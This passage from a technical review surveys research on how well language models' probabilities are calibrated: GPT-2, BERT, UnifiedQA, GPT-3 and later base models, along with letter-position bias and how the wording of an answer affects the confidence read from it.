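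*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) compared translation transformers trained with and without label smoothing. Raising the temperature lowered the ECE of the model trained on ordinary targets, so that model had been overconfident. The model trained with label smoothing was already calibrated, and changing its temperature in either direction raised its ECE. Yet the model trained on ordinary targets had the lower log loss on the reference translations at every temperature. The designers of translation transformers had altered the loss in a way that counteracts overconfidence, so the low ECE of these models is weak evidence that log loss alone produces calibration.

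Models with a low average calibration error also had large errors on particular tokens. Kumar and Sarawagi found the worst calibration on the token that marks the end of a sentence. When one LSTM predicted this token with a confidence between 90% and 95%, it was right only 60% of the time. The transformer gave the token too little probability. Temperature scaling, which treats all tokens alike, raised the transformer's ECE from 2.9% to 5.4%. A correction that depended on the token and its original probability lowered the ECE to 1.7%.

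Kumar and Sarawagi also checked one of the convolutional models from the Facebook toolkit that Ott and colleagues had used, and agreed that it was well calibrated. They could not explain why it differed from their own six models.

All of their token measurements used human text as the context. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) measured calibration while models generated their own translations in three language pairs. Models trained with label smoothing were well calibrated on reference translations but severely miscalibrated when each prediction followed the model's own earlier output. They attribute this to the same mismatch that causes the drift in GPT-2's long passages.

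### GPT-2's most confident answers

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested the model on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They gave the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, a few example questions with answers before each test question. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. GPT-2 got 4.1% of the questions right. On the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest, it got 63.1% right.

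The sentence that reports the second figure also describes GPT-2's answer probabilities as "well calibrated", but the paper gives no ECE, reliability diagram or average confidence to support this. The two accuracies show good discrimination, since about 15% of all the right answers fell in the most confident 1% of questions. They do not test calibration, because they depend only on how the model's confidence ranked the questions.

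The only confidences in the paper are in a list of GPT-2's 30 most confident answers. Their probabilities run from 83.4% for "Charles Darwin" as the author of *On the Origin of Species* down to 45.2%, with a mean of 59%. The researchers marked 22 of the 30 as right, which is 73%:

| Answers | Mean probability | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 most confident | 69% | 12 (80%) |
| Next 15 | 49% | 10 (67%) |

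A calibrated model should get about 18 of these answers right, though the number could easily be 5 higher or lower by chance. The list is therefore consistent with either calibration or moderate underconfidence. It gives no information about the other questions, nearly all of which GPT-2 got wrong. To be calibrated on the whole set, the model would need an average confidence of about 4%.

The list also shows how much measured accuracy depends on how answers are marked. The answer "A" (probability 70.6%) for the most common blood type in Sweden was marked wrong. Type A is the most common there, so the reference answer was probably worded differently. Other answers marked wrong were real mistakes, such as "Montana" (52.3%) for the state on Montana's western boundary.

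The claim of good calibration may still be true. GPT-2's loss was similar on its training text and on held-out web pages, so it had not overfitted in the way that made image classifiers overconfident. But Radford and colleagues published no measurement that would confirm or refute the claim.

### Class labels from BERT and RoBERTa

Overfitting was a more serious possibility for encoder models, because they were trained further on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer and more varied initial training, on three tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two sentences mean the same. In the completion task, it picks the most plausible continuation of a passage from four. In each task, the event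 is that the model's top choice matches the dataset's label.

They tested each model on held-out examples from the dataset it had trained on, and also on a different dataset for the same task. For paraphrases, for instance, the training pairs were questions from the website Quora and the new pairs were tweets. These are their results in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Test set | BERT accuracy | BERT ECE | BERT ECE after temperature scaling | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ECE | RoBERTa ECE after temperature scaling |
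|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, same dataset | 90.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 91.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Inference, new dataset | 73.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 78.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase, same dataset | 90.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 91.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Paraphrase, new dataset | 87.6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 86.7 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Completion, same dataset | 79.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 82.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Completion, new dataset | 34.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 41.7 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

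On familiar data, BERT and RoBERTa were both close to calibrated without any correction. Their best temperatures on this data were between 0.99 and 1.39, so fine-tuning had caused some overconfidence, but far less than people had expected from image classifiers. RoBERTa was more accurate and better calibrated than BERT on all three familiar test sets.

Desai and Durrett also tested two much smaller networks that had learned only from the labelled examples. The smaller one, with 382,000 parameters against BERT's 110 million, had an ECE of 1.0% on the familiar inference data, lower than either transformer's. Its ECE on the new completion data was 40.4%. The first stage of training therefore improved calibration mainly when the test data changed.

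Even so, the transformers' calibration worsened on every new dataset, and the correction learned on the old data did not always work on the new data. On the tweets and the new completion data, the best temperatures would have been between 2.8 and 3.6, but finding them required labelled examples from those datasets. The completion result is also partly due to how the dataset was built, because its creators chose wrong endings that exploit the weaknesses of such models. BERT's accuracy on it was 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

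Label smoothing had opposite effects on the two kinds of test. For RoBERTa on the completion task, it raised ECE from 1.8% to 8.8% on the familiar data and lowered it from 11.9% to 2.1% on the new data. The rise is about what would be expected from the 0.9 target. The fall occurred because smoothing reduces confidence everywhere, which offset the model's overconfidence on the new data. Good calibration on an unfamiliar dataset therefore does not by itself show that a model detects when it lacks knowledge.

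### Confidence in the text of an answer

Jiang and colleagues asked whether the probabilities of generative models are calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". They mainly tested T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. The model was given a question with answer options, and its confidence in each option was the probability it assigned to that option divided by the total for all the options. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

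They tested the models on a group of multiple-choice datasets, mostly about science, everyday situations and reading comprehension, and on a harder set of exam questions from many subjects. The figures are again in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, mixed datasets | ECE, mixed datasets | Accuracy, exam questions | ECE, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 31.3 | 23.1 | 26.8 | 24.8 |
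| T5 | 11 billion | 35.9 | 20.6 | 27.4 | 23.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 76.9 | 9.5 | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 81.6 | 6.7 | 47.9 | 17.5 |

These ECEs understate how overconfident the models were, because they pool all the options and not only the one the model chose. Each exam question has four options, exactly one of which is correct, and the model's confidences in them add up to 1. If its confidence in the chosen option is too high by *g*, its confidence in the other three must be too low by *g* in total. The errors add up to 2*g* over four options, an average of *g*/2. An ECE of 22.2% therefore corresponds to a gap of about 44 points on the chosen answers, if the errors all run in this direction. The smaller UnifiedQA model would then have been about 88% confident in answers that were right 44% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' charts fit this estimate, since most of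 the confidences in them are close to 0 or 1.

T5's poor results are easier to explain. It was originally trained to fill in missing stretches of web text, so nothing in its training resembled a question followed by options. On the exam questions its accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing. The other generative models, BART and a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters, were also poorly calibrated at first, with ECEs of 22.5% and 24.4% on the mixed datasets. Fine-tuning them the same way as UnifiedQA lowered BART's ECE to 16.6%. It raised GPT-2's accuracy from 27.2% to 41.4% but barely changed its ECE.

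The larger models were better calibrated, contrary to what Guo and colleagues had found for image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data does not limit language models the way it limits an image classifier trained on a small dataset, so larger language models use their extra capacity to model text and store facts. Part of the improvement came from higher accuracy. A model that is always certain has an ECE proportional to its error rate, so getting more answers right is enough to reduce its ECE. If UnifiedQA's ECE had fallen only in proportion to its errors, the larger model would have scored 7.6% on the mixed datasets and 20.5% on the exam questions. It actually scored 6.7% and 17.5%, so size improved calibration beyond its effect on accuracy.

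UnifiedQA's training loss may have contributed to its overconfidence. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct answer's text without comparing it with the other options, but Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by making that comparison. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model further with log loss on the compared probabilities, its ECE fell to 6.5% on the mixed datasets and 16.1% on the exam questions. A different loss, which pushes the correct option ahead of the others by a set margin, gave 5.7% and 14.4%. Temperature scaling then lowered these to 4.9% and 7.5% without reducing accuracy. A simple rescaling could therefore remove much of the miscalibration. They also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on how the answer is worded.

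### GPT-3 on exam questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, usually called MMLU, that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. The researchers used it to test GPT-3, an OpenAI decoder model with 175 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Each prompt named the subject, gave the question with four lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers read the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", so the length and wording of the options did not directly affect the score.

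GPT-3 answered 37.7% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained only the question (a zero-shot prompt) and 43.9% when five solved examples came first (a few-shot prompt). To check calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues compared its mean confidence with its accuracy in each subject:

| Prompt | Largest gap in any subject | Correlation across subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 24 points | 0.63 |
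| Few-shot | 14 points | 0.81 |

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated and did not have an accurate sense of what it knows. Even with solved examples in the prompt, it made some mistakes with high confidence. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs.

The largest gap among 57 subjects would be sizeable by chance even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Some subjects have only 100 test questions, and accuracy on 100 questions can easily differ by 5 points from the model's long-run accuracy. If all 57 subjects had 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model's largest gap would typically be 11 or 12 points. With 250 questions each, which is about the real average, it would be about 8 points. The few-shot gap of 14 points is therefore not far above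 what chance could produce, but the zero-shot gap of 24 points is much too large to be explained by chance.

The correlations are closer to a measure of discrimination. They show whether GPT-3 was more confident in the subjects where it was more accurate, and adding 20 points to its confidence in every subject would leave them unchanged. By this measure, its confidence did carry information about its strengths, especially when it was given examples.

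Subject-level gaps between confidence and accuracy can also be larger or smaller than the ECE. Suppose a model is 50% confident on every question in two subjects of equal size and gets 70% right in one and 30% in the other. Each subject has a gap of 20 points, but the ECE for the whole test is zero, because all the questions share one bin and half of the answers in it are right. A model could also be overconfident on half the questions in a subject and underconfident on the rest, which would give a subject gap of zero and a high ECE. Hendrycks and colleagues also used individual questions within each subject to calculate the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives extra weight to large gaps. This error was 19.4% for elementary mathematics with a zero-shot prompt, so GPT-3's miscalibration there did not result from averaging.

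### Why the verdicts differed

The five studies of transformers checked different events and summarised the results in different ways:

| Study | Model | Event | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sarawagi | Translation transformer | The token is the next one in a human translation | ECE over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability | 2.9% |
| Radford and colleagues | GPT-2, base model | The generated answer matches the reference | Accuracy on the most confident 1% | 63.1%, against 4.1% overall |
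| Desai and Durrett | BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned | The top label matches the dataset's | ECE of the top label | 1.8–2.7% on familiar data, 3.6–12.6% on new data |
| Jiang and colleagues | UnifiedQA (3 billion), fine-tuned | The text of an option is the correct answer | ECE over all options | 9.5% and 22.2% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-3, base model | The chosen letter is correct | Largest gap in any subject | 24 points zero-shot, 14 few-shot |

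Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The results cited as evidence of GPT-2's good calibration show discrimination instead, so they don't conflict with the high ECE that Jiang and colleagues found for a smaller GPT-2 on other questions.

BERT's labels were better calibrated than UnifiedQA's generated answers, by more than the difference in their ECEs, because the BERT study counted only the top choice while the UnifiedQA study diluted the error by averaging over all the options. Fine-tuning for class labels applies log loss to the same probability that researchers later measure, whereas UnifiedQA's fine-tuning applied it to the text of the correct answer. When Jiang and colleagues applied the loss to the comparison between options instead, ECE fell by between a quarter and a third. The choice of loss therefore explains part of the difference, but most of the error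 remained.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't predict how well calibrated these models were. The fine-tuned BERT was well calibrated on familiar data, and T5 was better calibrated after fine-tuning than before. On the MMLU questions, however, the base model GPT-3 was better calibrated than the fine-tuned UnifiedQA. The larger UnifiedQA's ECE of 17.5% corresponds to an average gap of about 35 points between confidence and accuracy on its chosen answers, which is more than GPT-3's gap in its worst subject. UnifiedQA was slightly more accurate than GPT-3 but much more overconfident. Other differences complicate the comparison, since GPT-3 is 16 times larger and answered with a letter, while UnifiedQA's confidence came from the wording of the options.

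The idea that models are better calibrated on familiar material fits more of the results than any of these distinctions. BERT and RoBERTa were close to calibrated on new examples from the datasets they had trained on and worse on every other dataset tested. T5 was poorly calibrated on a format it had not been trained on. The gaps between GPT-3's confidence and its accuracy shrank when its prompt included solved examples, which showed the format without changing any parameters. This pattern also follows from the argument about log loss, because training corrects confidence only on the kinds of text that a model sees often.

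GPT-3's few-shot result was the most promising sign of calibration in large base models, but it came from one model and averages over subjects. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested lettered answers question by question in models of increasing size.

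## What changed with larger models and lettered answers?

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, introduced Gopher, a DeepMind decoder model with 280 billion parameters, and tested it on the MMLU questions that GPT-3 had answered with unreliable confidence. After a prompt with five worked examples, they compared the probabilities of the completions "(A)", "(B)", "(C)" and "(D)" and took the most probable one as Gopher's answer. Gopher got 60.0% of the questions right, against 43.9% for GPT-3. They described Gopher's predictions as calibrated. Their evidence is a chart with one point for each subject, which averages over questions as the GPT-3 test did, and they give no ECE.

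Srivastava and colleagues introduced BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks contributed by many researchers, in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022) and analysed a wide range of models on it. Kadavath and colleagues report that this earlier work found that calibration improves with model size. They write that this promising result led them to try several multiple-choice formats, and they took many of their questions from BIG-bench.

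### One letter for each answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They illustrate their formats with the question "Who was the first president of the United States?":

| Format | Text after the question | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench default | choice: Barack Obama; choice: George Washington; choice: Michael Jackson | George Washington |
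| Lettered | (A) Barack Obama; (B) George Washington; (C) Michael Jackson | (B) |
| "None of the above" | (A) Barack Obama; (B) George Washington; (C) none of the above | (B) |
| True/False | Proposed answer: George Washington; (A) True; (B) False | (A) |

The models were better calibrated when they answered with an option's letter than when they had to write out the option in full, as the BIG-bench default format requires. Both formats list the options before the model answers.

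A model that has to write out its answer can word the same choice in several ways. Suppose it puts 80% of its probability on Washington and 20% on Obama. It might split the 80% equally between "George Washington" and plain "Washington", while all of Obama's share goes to "Barack Obama". If the listed options are the full names, a researcher who compares only those wordings gets 0.40 and 0.20, which normalizes to a confidence of 0.67 in Washington. If the options are lettered and Washington is (B), all 80% goes to B. The brackets are the same for every option, so only the letter's token distinguishes the answers.

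Listing the options matters as well. Without a list, the model could word the same answer in many ways, so Kadavath and colleagues would not expect its probabilities to be calibrated. The list also makes the question easier, because the model only has to compare a few candidates, including the right one.

### Model size and worked examples

The largest models' confidence closely matched their accuracy on the combined BIG-bench multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Calibration was typically good with no worked examples in the prompt and better with five. They present the ECEs in charts, without a table of values.

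Kadavath and colleagues got similar results on harder material, such as LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a model that reproduces popular beliefs should do badly on it. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on its original form, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline when the options were listed, and the large models were well calibrated. This fits the idea that a model may repeat a misconception in ordinary prose but not when answering an exam question.

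The worked examples came from the tests themselves. For BIG-bench, each example came from the same task as the question, so it could show the model what the task required as well as how to format an answer. The improvement from zero to five examples could therefore be due to either or both.

Across BIG-bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant a perfect score, since guessing scores higher on tasks with fewer options. The lack of correlation suggests that these models, unlike the overconfident UnifiedQA, were less confident on at least some of the tasks where they scored poorly.

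But BIG-bench tasks vary greatly in size, and chance inflates the ECE of small tasks, which could hide a weak correlation. Pooling the tasks can also hide calibration errors on individual ones. Kadavath and colleagues show calibration curves for several large tasks on which the models were fairly badly calibrated.

### "None of the above" and True/False questions

A model can choose among listed options by judging only their relative plausibility. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether it could also judge each option independently by replacing the last option of each question, (D) on MMLU, with "none of the above". Where (D) had been correct, "none of the above" became the right answer, and the model had to reject the other three options to choose it. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but they considered it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.

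Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on option (D), "none of the above", became much worse. Even the model with 52 billion parameters chose it too rarely. Neither five nor twenty worked examples corrected this, although they showed the option in use.

One explanation is that the model can rank answers but cannot detect when all of them are wrong. Another is that it is biased against the phrase "none of the above", perhaps because that is seldom the right answer in the exams in its training data. Replacing the option tests both at once. In either case, 80% on option (B) in an ordinary question means that (B) is much more plausible than the alternatives, but the model might not give (B) 80% if the list could contain no right answer.

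The True/False format removes the competing options. For each BIG-bench question, Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked separately whether each was true. More capable models were again more accurate and better calibrated. The largest model was very well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Answers it rated almost certainly true were wrong more often than those probabilities implied, and answers it rated almost certainly false were right more often. These extremes matter most to someone who wants to accept a model's most confident answers without checking them.

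Half of the proposed answers in this test were right, by design, and the largest model's calibration depends on that proportion. Suppose that 80% of the answers it rates at 0.80 are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If someone instead proposed all four options of each question in turn, only a quarter of the proposed answers would be right. Unless the model adjusted for the larger share of wrong answers, the odds for answers rated at 0.80 would fall to 4 to 3, an accuracy of 57%.

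The tests supplied all these proposed answers. Kadavath and colleagues also used the format to have models judge their own answers, which was harder.

### Preferences for labels and positions

A letter's probability can also depend on things unrelated to the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in GPT-2 and in three sizes of GPT-3. In one task, the model read four film reviews labelled Positive or Negative and then labelled a new one. Reordering the four reviews could change the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%.

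"Calibrate Before Use" traced the instability to three tendencies. The models favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels near its end. After three Positive examples and a final Negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative. The models also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. When GPT-3 sorted articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

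Zhao and colleagues measured such a bias by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but with one pair of examples GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its value for "N/A" and rescaled the results to sum to 100%. A 70% probability for Positive would become about 59%. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks. Zhao and colleagues call this "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a scale, and they distinguish it from the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model could give each label 50% for "N/A" and still be overconfident about real reviews.

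Lettered answers have the same problem. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 decoder models, including base models and assistants. They gave the base model LLaMA-30B 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. It chose A for 34.6% of them, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%. They also moved the right answers of the whole test to a single letter:

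| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

The three base models favoured different letters, and Llama-2-70B was much less biased than the others. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within model families, although models trained on the same text should share the bias if it came simply from how often each letter appears in answer keys. Worked examples reduced the bias but could also change its direction.

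Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models preferred certain letters or certain positions in the list. For the assistant model GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting the letters in a random order, so that B might mark the first option, hardly reduced the imbalance. Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice nearly eliminated it. They concluded that letters were the main cause, although some models, including LLaMA-30B, still had a marked preference for certain positions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes part of this. In its own version of the shuffling test, the paper could not rule out position as a cause because the effect varied so much between models. Replacing the letters with rare symbols also failed to remove the bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answers on a teaching exam through all four positions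 and found that some newer models avoided option D.

These preferences complicate any reading of a letter's probability as the model's belief. Zheng and colleagues treat that probability as the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option's content:

$$P(\text{letter}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{content})$$

Suppose a model has a prior of 0.40 for the letter A and 0.20 for each of B, C and D. Based on content alone, it gives one answer a probability of 0.50, another 0.30, and the last two 0.10 each. If the 0.50 answer is at B and the 0.30 answer is at A, multiplying each letter's prior by its answer's probability gives 0.10 for B, 0.12 for A and 0.02 for each of the others. After normalisation, B has 0.38 and A has 0.46, so the model picks the answer that is less probable based on content. If the two answers swap places,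 the 0.50 answer gets 0.67 instead of 0.38, although its probability based on content is the same.

Researchers can estimate a model's prior for each letter without knowing the right answers. Rotating the answer options through the four letters pairs each letter with each option once. In the product of a letter's four probabilities, the model's beliefs about the options contribute the same factor for every letter, so any difference between the letters' products comes from the priors. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and use it to correct the rest.

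They call the corrected quantity the model's "true belief". The name depends on their assumptions that reordering the options doesn't change the belief and that the prior doesn't depend on the order of the contents. The method assumes a stable belief exists and doesn't test for one. Averaging each option's probability over the rotations requires fewer assumptions. A confidence that changes little under rotation is more plausibly a belief about the answer than a confidence measured from a single ordering.

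Good overall calibration doesn't rule out a bias towards certain letters, because overconfidence on one letter can offset underconfidence on another. Checking each letter separately would reveal the error. Kadavath and colleagues plotted option (D) on its own for their "none of the above" comparison, which showed the model's bias against that phrase.

### Base models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly treat the good calibration of base models on lettered questions as established, and their own measurements largely confirm it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU. They used the lettered format, and also asked about each of the four options separately whether it was right:

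| Base model | Accuracy, lettered | ECE, lettered | ECE, True/False | Brier score, True/False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

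The test probably had only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because all six accuracies correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 285. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the lettered ECE as covering all four options, but the values fit a calculation on the chosen answers alone. One of their assistant models is right 58% of the time and has an ECE of 0.42, about twice the maximum possible if all four options were pooled. With 285 chosen answers in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. Five of the six base models are close to that range, and only the larger Gemma is clearly worse.

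Model size makes little difference to the ECEs for lettered answers. They fall slightly with size in the Llama and Qwen families, though chance could explain the drops, and rise in the Gemma family. This doesn't contradict the 2022 trend, which began with much weaker models. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 is more accurate on its MMLU questions than Gopher was on the full test, though Gopher had 70 times as many parameters. A small model from 2025 may already be capable enough to be well calibrated on such questions.

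The True/False results vary much more across models. Llama's ECE falls from 0.191 in the smaller model to 0.027 in the larger one, while both Qwen models are far worse calibrated than in the lettered format. The smaller Gemma has the lowest ECE of all, but its confidence barely separates right options from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.188, and a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.1875, since one option in four is right. The larger Llama has both a low ECE and a Brier score of 0.099, so its confidence does separate right options from wrong ones.

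Two other studies support the result for lettered answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.021, 0.031 and 0.053 for three base models on a corrected version of MMLU. The least accurate of the three was the best calibrated, which is consistent with the lack of correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-bench tasks. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that the probabilities of answer choices were well calibrated for most models, but badly miscalibrated for the assistant versions of the Llama 2 and Mistral models.

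Later work also found that lettered answers are not always necessary for good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with half a billion to 70 billion parameters on open questions without answer options. The base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence, as long as answers with the same meaning counted as one.

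## How is confidence read when an answer can be worded in many ways?

When a question has lettered options, a model can express its choice in a single token. Most questions have no such options, so the model answers with a string of tokens and could word the same answer differently. To measure the model's confidence in such an answer, an observer has to decide which probabilities to combine.

### Probability split among wordings

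The usual starting point is the product of the answer's token probabilities, written *P(y | x)* for an answer *y* to a question *x*. This product favours short answers, so "United States of America" can never score higher than "United States", even though both name the same country.

Wording can matter far more than length. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a passage about Addison, who practises for months before a driving test, and a question that asks how to describe him, with the options "excited", "careless" and "devoted". The correct answer, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04. Reworded as "dedicated", it got 0.94, while "dedication" got 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. These four values add up to 1.48, so they can't all be shares of one distribution. Each may be a wording's share against the two wrong options. Either way, an observer who scored only "devoted" would conclude that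 the model gave the correct answer very little probability, even though it gave "dedicated" 0.94.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is a particular string that expresses an idea, and strings that express the same idea compete for a limited amount of probability. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but most people would write "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability the model gives to "bathtub" doesn't count towards "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option with a more common name can get a higher probability. The model is still predicting text correctly, since people do write "whirlpool bath" less often.

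*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures how much probability the options lose in this way:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \bigr)$$

Here ℓ is a listed option and *G* with subscript ℓ is the set of all strings with the same meaning as ℓ, including ℓ. The loss cannot exceed the total probability of strings outside the list. If that total is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition between wordings cannot have changed the model's choice.

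Strings outside the list of options can affect the model's confidence in its top answer even when they can't change which answer ranks first. Suppose four options get 0.50, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and the other 0.20 goes to strings outside the list. The top option leads by 0.30, so it would stay first even if all the outside strings were synonyms of the second option. But the total probability of the top option's meaning is 0.70 if all the outside strings are synonyms of it, and 0.50 if none are.

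### Rescoring the listed options

When a question comes with options, the simplest correction is to divide each option's probability by the options' total probability. In the example above, the top option would get 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. That figure is right only if the probability of strings outside the list is divided among the four meanings in the same proportions as the probability of the listed ones. This correction also doesn't help when the correct option has a low probability because its name is rare.

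Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare names by dividing by how probable the option is without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The denominator is the answer's probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "whirlpool bath" gets the higher score because the question makes it 100 times as likely and "puddle" only 4 times as likely.

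This score raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of everyday knowledge, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of elementary science questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of school science questions, so rare wording was not always the main obstacle. These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. The score can be far above 1, so it can't be read as a confidence without conversion.

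Jiang and colleagues instead tried to recover the missing probability by adding up several wordings of each option:

$$P(y) = \sum_{q \,\in\, \text{para}(y)} P(q \mid x)$$

They generated the wordings by machine-translating each option into German and back. They made ten German versions of each option and translated each version back into English ten ways, then kept the five most frequent distinct wordings out of the 100. They added up the probabilities of an option's wordings and divided by the total over all options, as before. Such a sum is a probability only if it counts nothing twice. If no token marks the end of the answer, the probability of "United States" already includes that of "United States of America", so adding the two counts the longer answer twice.

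The improvement in calibration was small. For the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model, after further training on comparisons between options, ECE fell from 5.7% to 5.1% on the mixed datasets and from 14.4% to 12.2% on the exam questions. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on both. On questions whose answer is a phrase from a passage, ECE stayed at 11.4%. Using more paraphrases, up to about ten, helped a little.

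Temperature scaling, which ignores wording, had lowered the exam figure to 7.5%. Probability split across wordings therefore seems to explain only a small part of this model's overconfidence, and the Addison example is probably not typical. The prompt listed the options, and fine-tuning had taught the model to reproduce one of them. This would leave little probability for other wordings. The five machine translations may also have missed the wordings that mattered.

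### Scoring free-text answers

Without a list of options, an answer's probability can't be divided by the total for all the options. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of getting a confidence from the answer alone. Their main model was code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that they call GPT-3. It answered questions from three datasets without access to documents, and an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference.

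One measure of confidence is the per-token average, which is the *n*th root of the probability of an answer with *n* tokens. The other comes from sampling ten answers, taking the most frequent one as the model's answer and using its share of the ten as the confidence. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly ask for single facts, while HotpotQA questions require at least two steps of reasoning.

| Dataset | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
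|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Per-token average | 73.8% | 3.8% | 0.159 |
| TriviaQA | Share of samples | 73.2% | 11.9% | 0.165 |
| Natural Questions | Per-token average | 40.5% | 18.9% | 0.233 |
| Natural Questions | Share of samples | 40.2% | 14.3% | 0.201 |
| HotpotQA | Per-token average | 29.8% | 25.0% | 0.235 |
| HotpotQA | Share of samples | 28.5% | 20.7% | 0.199 |

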